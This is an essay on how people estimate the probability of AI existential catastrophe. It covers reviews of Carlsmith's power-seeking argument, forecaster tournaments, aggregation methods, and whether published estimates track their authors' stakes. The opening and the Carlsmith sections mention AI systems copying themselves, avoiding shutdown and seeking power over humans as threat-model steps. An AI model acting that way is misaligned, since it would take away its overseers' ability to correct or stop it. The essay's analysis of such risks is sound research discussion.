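One piece of evidence may do little to settle disagreement about AI risk. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The participants looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

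### Twelve reviews of the same argument

Informed readers' opinions of Carlsmith's figures are one clue to the limits of the defensible range, which no formula gives. Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, asked for reviews of a draft, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) collects reviews by 12 people, some added later. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers.

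| Step | Lowest reviewer | Median reviewer | Highest reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 10% | 70% | over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 0.1% | 58% | 80% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 10% | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | under 1% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 50% | 90% | 98% | 40% |

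The table leaves out one answer to step six that probably came from a misreading. It also leaves out Nate Soares's answers after step one, because he combined the later steps.

Doubling or halving the odds is a modest change compared with these disagreements. Only 9 of the reviewers' 32 answers on steps three to five fall within the resulting ranges. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and five of the 12 lie between 0.9% and 17.6%.

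The extremes are a poor guide to what one person could defend, because the reviewers started with different beliefs. The six reviewers in the middle gave estimates between 0.5% and 12%. Carlsmith's own testing is more direct, because the person and the evidence stay the same. Carlsmith put low and high figures into the six steps and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith also admits that the central estimate moves between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood" and on which considerations come to mind. If mood can change a careful author's estimate by a factor of ten, a wish held for years plausibly could too.

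Anything from about 1% to 20% therefore seems defensible for someone who accepts the six steps. The agreement between the figures is weaker support for this conclusion than it appears, because the reviewers had all read Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own and may have anchored on them.

The reviews also show that people do not always shift every step's probability in the same direction. David Wallace gave step one a 10% chance and step four 95%, while an anonymous software engineer gave them 90% and 10%, yet both ended up at about 2%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three steps and far more optimistic on the last three. Someone who checked only the final estimates for bias would miss these differences.

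### Which past cases are relevant?

So far, everyone has accepted the same six-step structure and disagreed about the numbers in it. People can also choose a different inferential rule, as participants in the taxi problem did when they decided whether to use the share of green taxis.

One such choice is which past events to compare AI with. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had gone from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, although each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

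Neither comparison closely matches the case of AI. Carlsmith calls the argument from other species "suggestive, but far from airtight", because chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. Slow change in the past is also weak evidence about a technology that might itself speed up change. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, adds a comparison with religious predictions of the end of the world, which have so far always been wrong. But only survivors can compile such a record, so it would contain no correct predictions of extinction however high the risk had been.

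The estimate also depends on the question. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being. On that question, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. People who describe themselves as deeply worried or fairly relaxed about AI may partly be choosing which of these questions to answer, much as people can choose a flattering meaning of "sensitive".

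### Who has to prove what?

Another choice is what to assume when neither side can prove its case. David Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and gave step three a probability of 0.1%. Changing only that step in Carlsmith's calculation lowers the result from 5.1% to 0.01%. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers 5% much too low. Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on several conditions all being met.

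*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which a catastrophe requires all six conditions, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough. If survival required six independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be 0.8⁶, or 26%, and the risk would be 74%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether catastrophe or survival is treated as the outcome that needs the long list of conditions.

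Estimates with many steps are also prone to error. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% would give five certain steps a combined probability of only 59%. People may also judge a later step without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and a catastrophe could happen in a way the list does not cover. Each of these errors makes the estimate too low. But the experiments on anchoring found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, which would make the estimate too high, so a person can cite whichever error supports the answer they want.

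Alexander places the burden of proof on those who expect AI to stop improving, because nobody has a compelling argument for putting the limit at any particular point. This argument is strong for step one but gives less support to step five, where someone who predicts that humans will lose control also has to explain why they could not regain it. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, remains sceptical of forecasts of doom.

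In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) shows how much can depend on the standard of proof. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least 17%, which Lohn calls Belief, and at most 67%, which Lohn calls Plausibility. If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, it is 33%. Belief and Plausibility correspond closely to Gilovich's two questions, since someone who asks "Must I believe this?" will look at the 17% and someone who asks "Can I believe this?" will look at the 67%.

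Lohn thinks that much more of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance than from chance, so the gap between the two figures could be very wide. Two groups could agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe but give probabilities 250 times apart. Suppose both assign 0.05% to solid evidence for it. The sceptics assign 49.95% to solid evidence against it, and the concerned group only 0.15%. Each group treats the rest as ignorance and calculates a probability from the evidence alone. The sceptics get 0.05/(0.05 + 49.95), or 0.1%, and the concerned group gets 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. Lohn doubts that these were the groups' real views, but the example shows that asking separately about the evidence for and against a catastrophe can reveal where people disagree in a way that asking for a single probability does not.

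### Whose judgment counts?

Someone who does not trust their own judgment can defer to others, but they must then decide whom to trust and how much. The superforecasters gave an overall probability of 1%, while Carlsmith's revised estimate was more than 10%. If we take Carlsmith's figure as exactly 10% and weight the two equally, averaging the log-odds gives 3.2% and averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%.

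Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Carlsmith found their written arguments not very persuasive, and they had less of a track record on long-term questions. Step six was also largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill may not help. These objections are reasonable, but they are also the kind a motivated reader would look for. Carlsmith applied a useful check by imagining the opposite result. If higher estimates from the superforecasters would have strengthened the case for concern, then to be consistent Carlsmith had to let their lower ones weaken it. Imagining the opposite result also helped participants in the death-penalty experiment judge research more fairly.

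Deferring to a group requires a rule for combining its members' answers. The same 12 reviews of Carlsmith's argument support very different conclusions.

| How to combine the reviews | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the overall estimates | 1% |
| Median of the overall estimates | 3% |
| Median for each step, multiplied together | 9% |
| Ordinary average of the overall estimates | 17% |

Each rule is defensible. The ordinary average suits a reader who thinks one of the reviewers is right but has no idea which. The median prevents a few extreme answers from dominating. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the estimates, so it treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% the same as the difference between 1% and 10%. This lets the two smallest estimates pull it down a long way.

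In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates found a similar gap in a survey of 42 people who answered questions based on Carlsmith's steps, assuming that highly capable AI had been invented. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%. Bates instead treated each step as uncertain over a wide range and got a best estimate of 1.6%. Bates reasoned that a low value at any one step makes the whole product low, so most possible combinations are low.

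Suppose a danger requires only two steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The four combinations give risks of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Three of the four are below 10%, but the average is 25%, and someone who has to bet without knowing which combination is true should use the average. Bates's result therefore supports the claim that the risk is probably low better than it supports the claim that the chance of a catastrophe is 1.6%.

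### Should governments use such numbers?

If defensible rules can turn the same reviews into 1% or 17%, the estimates may not be worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can justify a probability with similar past events, a trusted theory or their own record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, for AI catastrophe, the first two do not exist and the third cannot be tested.

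They illustrate the last point with two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. That forecaster would greatly exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger, but a common scoring method would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. A good record on elections is therefore weak evidence about whether someone overestimates the chance of a very rare disaster.

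Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that guesses seem more authoritative when expressed as numbers, and that people interpret those numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing a 15% estimate of doom as techno-optimistic. Carlsmith, by contrast, worries that a phrase such as "significant risk" can hide a disagreement, whereas giving six probabilities shows where people disagree. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, likewise defends using probabilities for rare events in policy.

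Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to argue for restricting other people's freedom. They discuss several reasons why forecasts may be too high and set aside reasons why they may be too low. This may be a sound principle for deciding when a government can impose restrictions, but as a way to estimate the risk, it has the same flaw as checking only the studies that find speed cameras useless. They also believe that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident of that either.

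Cotra disagrees strongly with them about the danger but has some sympathy for their standards. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because people have biases and conflicts of interest. Rules such as peer review and registering a study's design in advance do not depend on anyone's honesty. Cotra expects that loosening these rules would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation.

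Such rules delay conclusions. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, about eighty years before a scientific consensus formed. Cotra fears that with AI the same caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. For example, a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow down experienced programmers. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they did not want to risk having to do their usual work without AI.

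Strict standards of evidence make it harder for people to argue for the estimate they want, but governments still have to decide what to do until the evidence meets those standards. Development continues if they wait for proof that AI is dangerous and stops if they wait for proof that it is safe, so people with a stake in either outcome have a reason to prefer the rule that produces it. Cotra hopes research can shorten the wait, since AI agents that misbehave in public give scientists something to test.

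## Published estimates of AI catastrophe: do they follow their authors' stakes?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported him. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes these events and a POLITICO poll from the following days. About half of the 2,064 American adults polled thought that AI leaders believed their own warnings.

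### The accusations

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects as clearly false three cynical explanations for AI companies' warnings of catastrophe. Some cynics thought the warnings were advertising, since a product intelligent enough to kill everyone must also be worth buying. Others thought the companies wanted to distract people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular explanation was regulatory capture, in which large companies persuade the government to ban everyone else from developing a dangerous technology.

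People who play down the danger face the opposite accusation, that they are protecting their investments. Alexander hints at it by noting that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a more careful case against the companies that doesn't depend on what their leaders believe. The warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing, and Lennard calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard adds that the people who profit from AI will probably also profit from investment in AI safety. Proof that Amodei is sincere would not answer this argument, because a sincere warning can take up just as much of the public's attention. But a warning that suits a company may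 still be true, and the company's interest may not have caused it. Lennard also mentions that AI shares fell during the warnings, which fits poorly with the idea that the warnings are advertising, although a few days of trading can't show what the executives expected.

Other critics doubt the sources of the estimates. Shendruk argues that such a number is supported only by the reputation of the person giving it. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* complains that the think tank RAND, in a report on the danger, overwhelmingly cites one circle of authors, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is a fair objection to counting such reports as separate evidence, since ten reports that rely on the same few authors may provide little more evidence than one.

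### Who would like which answer?

Nearly everyone who publishes an estimate has something to gain from a high one and something to gain from a low one.

| Group | Reasons to want a high estimate | Reasons to want a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Publicity, rules that keep out smaller rivals | Investment, freedom from restrictions |
| Safety researchers in companies | Budgets and influence for their teams | Salary, equity, loyalty to colleagues |
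| Other researchers in companies | The feeling of doing momentous work | Salary, equity, the comfort of thinking their work harmless |
| University researchers | Grants for safety research | A reputation for sober judgment |
| Safety charities | Donations, having been right all along | Relief from fear |
| Critics of present-day harms | Support for regulation | Attention and funding for other problems |

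Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, connects academics' reluctance to speculate with the "AI winters", periods when exaggerated promises had damaged the field's reputation. A computer scientist who remembers those periods may prefer a low estimate for reputational reasons, even if she owns no shares in AI companies.

There are so many possible motives that a critic can find one to fit any estimate after hearing it. If Amodei had said that AI was perfectly safe, the same critic could have accused him of reassuring investors. The accusation becomes testable only when someone says in advance which stake should matter and whether it should raise or lower the estimate. The desire for relief from fear may also matter less than the table suggests, since Thaler found no tendency to trust good news about the world.

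### Researchers in companies and universities

Researchers in companies should worry less than researchers in universities if money makes people play down the danger, but more if companies profit from alarm and their staff come to share it.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, compared researchers in companies with other researchers in a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Those in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, which fits the idea that working for a company makes people more relaxed about those risks. However, when asked for their biggest worry, 7% of those in companies mentioned hype, compared with 4% of the others, which is surprising, since people in companies benefit from hype.

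A question about training data is a sharper test, because requiring permission to use it could cost AI companies a lot of money. Among university researchers, 47% thought companies should need explicit permission to train AI on someone's text or images, compared with 43% of those in industry, a difference that was not statistically significant. Either employees do not simply adopt views that suit their employers, or one engineer's share of the cost is too small to affect their answer.

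The survey had no question about the probability of a catastrophe, so it can't show whether the two groups would give different figures. Only about 5% of the researchers contacted completed it, and those who did may not be typical. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because people choose employers partly based on what they already believe.

Suppose 1,000 graduates go into AI research. Half put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and half at 2%. Of the worried half, 150 join safety organisations and 50 join product teams. Of the relaxed half, 15 join safety organisations and 150 join product teams. The average estimate will then be about 18% in the safety organisations and 6.5% in the product teams. An observer would find that estimates follow stakes closely, although nobody has changed their mind.

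Self-selected groups can give very different estimates from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in a 2023 survey with a similar question. Self-selection can't account for the whole gap, because the Harvard question referred to "unimpeded" development and was asked more than two years later. But most audience members have no job or equity that depends on their answer.

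O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents' main worries differed more by their beliefs about the technology than by their employer. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may not have encountered the arguments for concern, or they may have ignored them because they found the idea silly or unwelcome.

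### What do researchers in general think?

Alexander's main evidence against a corporate plot is the 2024 round of a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Also, 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. These answers show that serious concern is common among people with no company to promote. But the survey doesn't rule out an effect of stakes, because its combined figures can't show whether researchers with equity would have answered differently without it.

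The people who design surveys have stakes too. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the series, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are. They particularly criticise the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) as the largest of its kind, with 2,778 researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues stress that only 3% of respondents to their own survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, and conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

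The two results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction some day may still worry more about fraud or unemployment now. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Including those about alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment would raise it to about 10% at most. Each team asked a reasonable question and got an answer close to the view it already held.

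Researchers also have an interest in the growth of their field, yet *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If the wish for funding and jobs were the main influence on their views, we would expect most of them to oppose this.

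### How much of the disagreement could stakes explain?

In the eight-week collaboration run by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group were experts in the field and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The experts' careers therefore depended on the subject, while the superforecasters mainly had a reputation for accuracy to protect. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

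In log-odds, the experts' estimate is −1.4 and the sceptics' is −6.7, a gap of 5.3. The motive term in Thaler's experiment on political news was about 0.19. If motives of that strength had raised the experts' estimate and lowered the sceptics', together they would account for 0.38, or 7% of the gap. Motives of 0.5 on each side would account for 19%. Even doubling the odds at all six of Carlsmith's steps, rather than halving them, would change the final estimate by only about 3.2.

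So stakes probably do not explain most of this disagreement, unless the wishes are far stronger than those in experiments. They could be, since a career matters more than a party's record on crime. A small wish can also have a large effect if it makes someone switch from one model of the world to another, as it seemed to do among Qiao's participants who picked a single cart. The gap between the groups is also wider than it would be between typical experts and forecasters, because the organisers recruited people who disagreed.

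Estimates by well-known individuals show no simple pattern either. Most figures in this table come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and Kokotajlo's comes from Alexander.

| Person | Position | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Runs an AI company | Under 0.01% |
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Runs SpaceX, which develops AI | 10–30% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 to warn about AI | 10–20% |
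| Yoshua Bengio | Academic who campaigns on AI risk | 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit | About 80% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Directs the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Wrote a book predicting extinction | Over 95% |

The estimates of the three people who run companies differ by a factor of at least 1,000, although all three need investors. Amodei and Musk give much the same figures as Hinton and Bengio, who have no company to promote. The highest estimates come from people whose work is warning about AI. This could be because a career in safety raises people's estimates, or because people with high estimates choose such careers.

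Some published estimates are for extinction and others for a permanent loss of control, and their assumptions also differ. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a 75% estimate by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo helps to run, with a 25% estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety. The 75% estimate assumes that AI development goes ahead at full speed, while the 25% estimate is for a takeover by 2100 without that assumption, so the two groups could give these figures even if they agreed about everything.

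### Amodei before Anthropic

Studying the same person before and after they acquire a stake avoids comparing people who differed from the start. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated how to prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

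In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei described his safety work and said he hoped AI developers would cooperate. He feared an arms race in which they would neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

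Amodei believed AI was dangerous years before he founded Anthropic, which is good evidence against the claim that he invented the danger to promote the company. His 2026 proposal for slowing AI also resembles what he wanted in 2017. This is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because OpenAI was already a leading laboratory in 2017 and its staff might have gained from an agreement among the leaders.

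But the record can't show whether a stake has changed the size of Amodei's estimate. Alexander's evidence would be the same whether running a company had lowered that estimate from 40% in 2013 to somewhere between 10% and 25%, or raised it from 5%. A proper comparison would need estimates for the same event from both dates, and would still have to allow for 13 years of new evidence about AI. Amodei may also have had a motive in 2013, such as wanting the respect of the people he was debating with.

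His case also suggests that beliefs can create stakes. Someone who thinks AI is coming and could be disastrous has a reason to start a company that promises to build it carefully. His fortune then depends on a view he already held, and a later observer may think he holds the view because of the fortune.

The same reasoning applies to people on the other side. LeCun dismissed fears of extinction for years before he started his company, so the company can't have caused his confidence, although he worked for Meta during much of that time. A reader who accepts early statements as a defence for Amodei but treats LeCun's $3 billion company as an explanation for his views applies two standards of proof.

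### People who gave up their shares

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. According to Alexander, dozens of others have left AI companies to warn about the danger or campaign against it.

These people were almost certainly not trying to raise the value of shares they were giving up. Coxon answered the accusation in posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, writing "This is not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but use milder language in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate their leaders' fears rather than exaggerate them. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have heard such conversations, but he could report only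 the ones he heard, and they support his case.

Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that their reasoning is unbiased, because people who engage in motivated reasoning are sincere too. Those who resign also acquire new stakes. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and if he now decided that the danger was small, he would have to accept that he had risked a fortune for little reason. A costly resignation might also strengthen the belief behind it, as in the experiments on cognitive dissonance. However, the people in those experiments argued against their original views, while Coxon and Kokotajlo acted on theirs.

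Paul Christiano was worried about AI throughout, but his published statements don't show whether he became more or less worried when he changed jobs. He worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit, and later gave a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The two statements can't be compared because the later one has no number and concerns a different period.

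Resignations are also a misleading guide to what the staff as a whole believes. If only 1% of a company's 3,000 employees think catastrophe is likely, 30 people have a reason to leave and warn the public, even if the other 2,970 think the danger is negligible. People who leave because they find their colleagues' fears absurd will seldom appear on television.

Some employees who stay at AI companies are also worried. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is a "real risk" of AI developing faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems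 despite safety risk*. However, signing required far less sacrifice from the signatories than resigning would have. They asked for the means to slow AI down, not an immediate halt, and a slowdown that applied to every company would not put their own employer at a disadvantage.

### Whose forecasts came true?

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against what happened, so we can test whether people with a stake in fast progress overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with actual progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders generally expected slightly too much. Todd found that developments company leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

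The leaders erred in the direction of their financial interest. But a reader who distrusted them for this reason and relied instead on superforecasters, who had much less at stake, would have been further from the truth. If we know that someone has a motive to exaggerate, we can tell which way they may be wrong but not by how much, and we can't assume that people without the motive are right.

Todd has a stake in this too. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now reports that his forecasts were too slow, an admission of error that makes his original argument look stronger.

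The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, has a larger set of scored predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
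| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but these are not independent tests, because all four depended on the same general improvement in language models.

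The results on climate technology suggest another reason for caution. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps experts want their field to succeed, or perhaps people enter a field because they expect a lot from it. Either way, someone who always expects rapid progress will seem to have good judgment whenever progress is rapid.

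Giving up a stake in a company does not prevent this error. Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely quickly. He and a colleague first estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives a revised estimate of about 75%, at which rate a change expected to take 12 months would take 16. The company leaders' predictions were too early by a similar amount. Since Kokotajlo no longer had the same financial interest, a shared belief about the technology may explain both errors better than money does.

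None of these scores measures the accuracy of an estimate of catastrophe. In Carlsmith's argument, faster progress mainly raises the probability of the first step, that powerful systems become feasible. A forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be badly wrong about whether people can control the systems. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on its 38 settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on those questions. The tournament therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of catastrophe, whatever their motives.

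### A study that could isolate the effect of a stake

To find out whether stakes change estimates, researchers would have to randomly give similar people different stakes. They can't assign careers, but they could use the surplus of qualified applicants for good research posts.

Suppose an AI company and a safety charity each fill jobs by lottery from their qualified applicants. Before the draw, every applicant anonymously estimates the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe and of each step leading to it. They all answer again a year later. Winners and losers had chosen the same kind of work, so self-selection can't explain a difference between them. If stakes affect estimates as expected, getting a job at the company should lower people's estimates, and getting one at the charity should raise them.

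A job also brings new colleagues and information, which could change a person's estimate for good reasons. The study therefore needs a second draw within the company. Half of the new employees would receive part of their pay in company shares that they couldn't sell for several years, and the other half would receive the same value in a fund that holds no AI companies. Both halves would hear the same arguments in the same offices, but only the first would lose money if the company's shares fell. The researchers could explain either result afterwards, so they should state beforehand whether they expect shares to lower estimates, as the reassurance story implies, or raise them, as the hype story does.

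An outside team would have to keep the answers secret, so that employees had no reason to say what their employer wanted to hear. The team could also test for selective scrutiny by giving all the employees the same set of reassuring and alarming studies, with equal numbers of known flaws in the two groups. If owning shares biases reasoning, employees who own them should find more of the flaws in the alarming studies than in the reassuring ones, and employees without shares should not show the same difference.

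Such a study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed in each half is roughly:

people per group = 15.7 × (spread / effect)²

The effect is how far the shares shift the average estimate in log-odds, and the spread is the standard deviation of the year's changes in people's estimates from other causes.

| Effect of the shares | Example, starting from 5% | People per group if the spread is 1 | People per group if the spread is 2 |
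|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Falls to 4.2% | 435 | 1,740 |
| 0.5 | Falls to 3.1% | 63 | 251 |

An effect of 0.19 would match the motive term in Thaler's experiment. Few companies hire enough researchers in a year for the study to detect a shift that small, particularly if people's estimates vary as much as Carlsmith's did with his mood. The study would have to include several companies or run for several years.

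Even then, it would measure only how some shares affect new employees. The effect might be much larger for a founder whose fortune and reputation depend on one company, but researchers can't use a lottery to choose who founds a company like Anthropic.

Researchers could begin a cheaper study without any company's cooperation by asking doctoral students in AI for their estimates every year, starting before they apply for jobs. If those who later join companies already give lower estimates than their peers as students, and the gap stays the same after they start work, self-selection is the likely explanation. If the gap appears or widens only after they start work, they have changed their minds because of either the stake or what they learned there, and the experiment with shares would be worth its cost.
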